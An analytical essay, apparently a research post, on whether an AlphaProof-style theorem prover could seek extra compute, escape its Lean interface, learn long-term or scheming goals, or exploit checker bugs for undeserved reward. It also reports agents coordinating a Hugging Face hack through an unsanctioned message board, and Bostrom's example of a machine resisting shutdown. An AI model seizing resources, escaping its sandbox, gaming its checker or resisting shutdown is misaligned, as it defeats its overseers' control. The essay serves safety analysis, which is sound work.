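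Resetting to the general model's weights after each problem prevents changes from building up over many problems. Any bad habit the network learned during a run would disappear along with the specialized weights. If DeepMind kept those weights for the next problem, small changes could accumulate over hundreds of runs. Resetting doesn't remove habits learned in main training, because they are already in the weights that every run starts from.

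### The argument for instrumental goals

People who worry about powerful AI systems with harmless goals usually worry about what those systems would do to achieve them. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, protect itself and its goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Such a system needn't value resources for their own sake to seek them, because they help with most goals it might have.

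In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligent machine's only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. More computing power would improve its chances, so it converts the Earth into computing hardware and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion.

*Superintelligence 12* quotes Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that being smart is different from wanting something. This is a good objection to the assumption that an intelligent machine will crave power. It doesn't answer Omohundro or Bostrom, who need only assume that the machine wants something and can plan well enough to see what would help. The post's more useful qualification is that large investments in infrastructure are less worthwhile when time horizons are short or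 goals take few resources to achieve.

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, as a Lean library of 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Riemann con leche* (2026), by the Lean developer Breitner, describes the proof as AI-written. The problem evidently needed much less than a planet's worth of hardware, though this doesn't refute Bostrom, whose imagined machine was far more capable than the people around it and cared only about solving it.

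The first step of the argument applies to AlphaProof, since its solve rates generally rose with compute. Suppose each full search has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proving some target. 500 TPU-days would allow 15,000 searches, which have a 14% chance of producing a proof, while ten times as many searches have a 78% chance. A system that wanted the proof and understood its own situation would therefore have a use for more compute. Whether it could get more depends on what its tactics can do.

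### What a tactic can obtain

In the published design, the network generates a tactic and Lean runs it. The network can't select the next statement, start another search or change its own budget, but it does have some influence over the computation, as this table shows.

| Way to get more compute | Can the network do it? | Could training reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call a heavier solver in one tactic | yes, within any time limit on tactics | yes, if the tactic is part of a proof |
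| Fail now, so that the next attempt gets a larger search | yes | no, since a failure gives the policy nothing to imitate |
| Prove variants quickly, which frees search for other statements | yes | yes, but for the proofs and not for the search they free |
| Run code that takes over other machines | only through a gap in the interface | only if the code is in an accepted proof |

The first row describes something that already happens. Heavier solvers do more work per tactic, and Wang and colleagues' prover used them more as training went on. One could call this acquiring resources, although the extra computing ends when the tactic does, and people set the tactic's time limit.

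The last row resembles Bostrom's example. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof language, and a proof's source can contain code that runs while Lean processes it. For this reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof from an exported file, so that any malicious code in the source couldn't interfere with the check. A restriction to tactics is therefore only as strong as the interface that enforces it. An interface can reject tactics that run general code, or run Lean on an isolated machine with no network connection. Hubert and colleagues' supplement doesn't describe what AlphaProof's interface does.

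Even if the interface had a gap, training would do little to reinforce a tactic that seized extra machines. The cap limits the number of simulations, so faster hardware would finish the same 16,000 sooner without adding any. Extra machines could help an attempt succeed only if the code also raised the cap or the attempt would otherwise have run out of time. They might help later attempts, but the tactic that obtained them would get no credit for that. Unless the tactic helped with the current proof, it would be a wasted step, and on the longest branch it would lower the return by 1.

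This argument is about what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out accidents. A network that learned from code as well as mathematics might occasionally write a tactic with side effects. If the proof succeeded anyway, the network would learn to imitate that tactic along with the useful ones. Isolating Lean also protects against this case.

### Goals within and beyond an episode

A network trained on short episodes doesn't necessarily care only about short episodes. To explain why, Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, first distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural unit that designers choose, such as one game of chess. An incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the results of its actions. Because the two may differ, Carlsmith recommends examining the training process closely and running experiments before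 assuming that they match.

They seem to match for AlphaProof's policy, because each proof's contribution to training depends on the attempt that produced it. An outer loop that selected among networks could lengthen the incentivized episode, but the published design doesn't include one.

Carlsmith also gives an upper bound on how far ahead training can directly push a model to care about outcomes. Training that runs from January to July can't penalize the model for ignoring anything that happens after July. Similarly, a three-day test-time run can't directly push the network to care about the fourth day. Keeping the weights from problem to problem would weaken this bound by turning many runs into one long training process, even if each attempt remained a separate episode.

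However, a model can learn a goal that extends beyond its training episodes. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins during those ten minutes or over all time. If both goals earn the same reward, the reward does not favor the shorter one. Another of Carlsmith's examples, closer to AlphaProof's work, is a model that gets five minutes for a maths problem. It may still care whether someone solves the problem after the five minutes are up, because "solve this problem" is a natural goal to learn and has no deadline.

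A goal of this kind can also reduce the model's reward. Carlsmith's maths model might spend its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this makes an eventual solution more likely. It would leave the problem unsolved, and training would push against whatever led it to write the letter. Designers can set up such choices deliberately, for example by offering the coin collector more coins later in return for fewer now and training against accepting. Carlsmith expects this to work best before a model understands that it is in training, because a model that understands this might refuse the offer just to protect its goal.

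AlphaProof can only output tactics, so it cannot write the letter. A network with the goal of proving the target in this attempt would propose nearly the same tactics as one with the goal of getting it proved eventually, so training would hardly distinguish between them. This restriction makes a long-term goal much less dangerous, but it also removes the situations in which training could expose and correct one. If someone later connected the same network to a wider set of actions, they could infer very little about its goal from its record in Lean.

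There are other reasons to doubt that AlphaProof's network has a long-term goal. Scheming, in Carlsmith's sense, means seeking reward in training in order to gain power later. It requires a model to understand that it is in training, and a proof state contains no information about that. Carlsmith considers it less clear that a model needs such awareness for coding than for work as a personal assistant, and theorem proving seems to need even less. The network also has no obvious way to tell how much of a run is left, because its value estimate predicts only how many more tactics a proof will take.

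### Faults in the checker

A prover can earn undeserved reward without reaching outside Lean. Suppose a bug lets one strange tactic close any goal, and the policy proposes that tactic once in a million samples. If each simulation draws one batch of six tactics, a search of 16,000 simulations samples at most 96,000. That search has up to a 9% chance of hitting the bug, and a hundred such searches would almost certainly find it.

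The resulting proof would consist of one tactic and earn −1, the best return any proof can have. The same tactic would work on every variant, so training would quickly make it more common, and the run would soon end with a worthless proof of the target. A larger compute budget would make this worse, because more search finds more faults. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so one clear warning sign would be that the bug let it do both to the same statement.

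The known cases are milder than this. Kripner and Straka's prover found 12 incorrect proofs through a gap in its interface with Lean, and Simonds and Yoshiyama's models got past a numerical check on integrals by restating the question. Neither case involved a bug in Lean's kernel. Breitner reports that discoveries of bugs in the kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. But as of December 3, 2026, Breitner hadn't seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. The apparent examples were publicity stunts. This is weak evidence about systems like AlphaProof, where a search can hit a fault by chance.

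A sound checker can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and nothing suggests that a model earned reward for the mismatch.

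For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed four things:

- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib.
- The library compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

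Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Breitner wrote one of the two, partly in response to the bugs of 2026.

People made these checks after the proof was complete, but timing matters more in reinforcement learning. A second checker that looked only at the final proof of the target could reject a false proof, but by then the network might have spent days learning to exploit the fault on variants. To prevent this, the system would have to recheck every proof before training on its tactics. Rechecking would probably take little compute compared with the search that found the proof.

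### Effort and reach

A system can have much more freedom than AlphaProof and still have no access to its own scoring. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and working methods. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, checks the proofs, assigns the scores and updates the practice problems. It ignores the agent's reports of success and verifies each proof again. It also rejects attempts to substitute a different theorem for the assigned one, and it undoes or rejects any change to its protected files.

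Under these rules, the agent went from solving 12.7% of a held-out set of competition problems at the start to 45.1% after 15 generations. Because the agent edits code that runs next to the scoring program, it needed more safeguards than a prover that can only propose tactics. Li and colleagues' rules limit what the agent can change, regardless of how much compute it has.

By contrast, OpenAI agents with general computer access used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

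In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one reader proposes limiting a paperclip-making AI's computing cycles, its energy and the area it may touch. The reader adds that Bostrom considered similar limits and still thought such an AI would be extremely difficult to constrain. Limiting cycles and energy restricts how much the AI can do, while limiting the area restricts what it can affect.

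A compute cap limits AlphaProof's effort only while the system can't change the cap, and that depends on the interface. If AlphaProof had general access to the machines it runs on, it could do damage with its present compute, and it might also be able to change the cap, which is a setting on one of those machines. With a thousand times the compute and its present secure interface, it would prove more theorems and search more thoroughly for any fault in its checker, but it would still have no way to acquire a computer.
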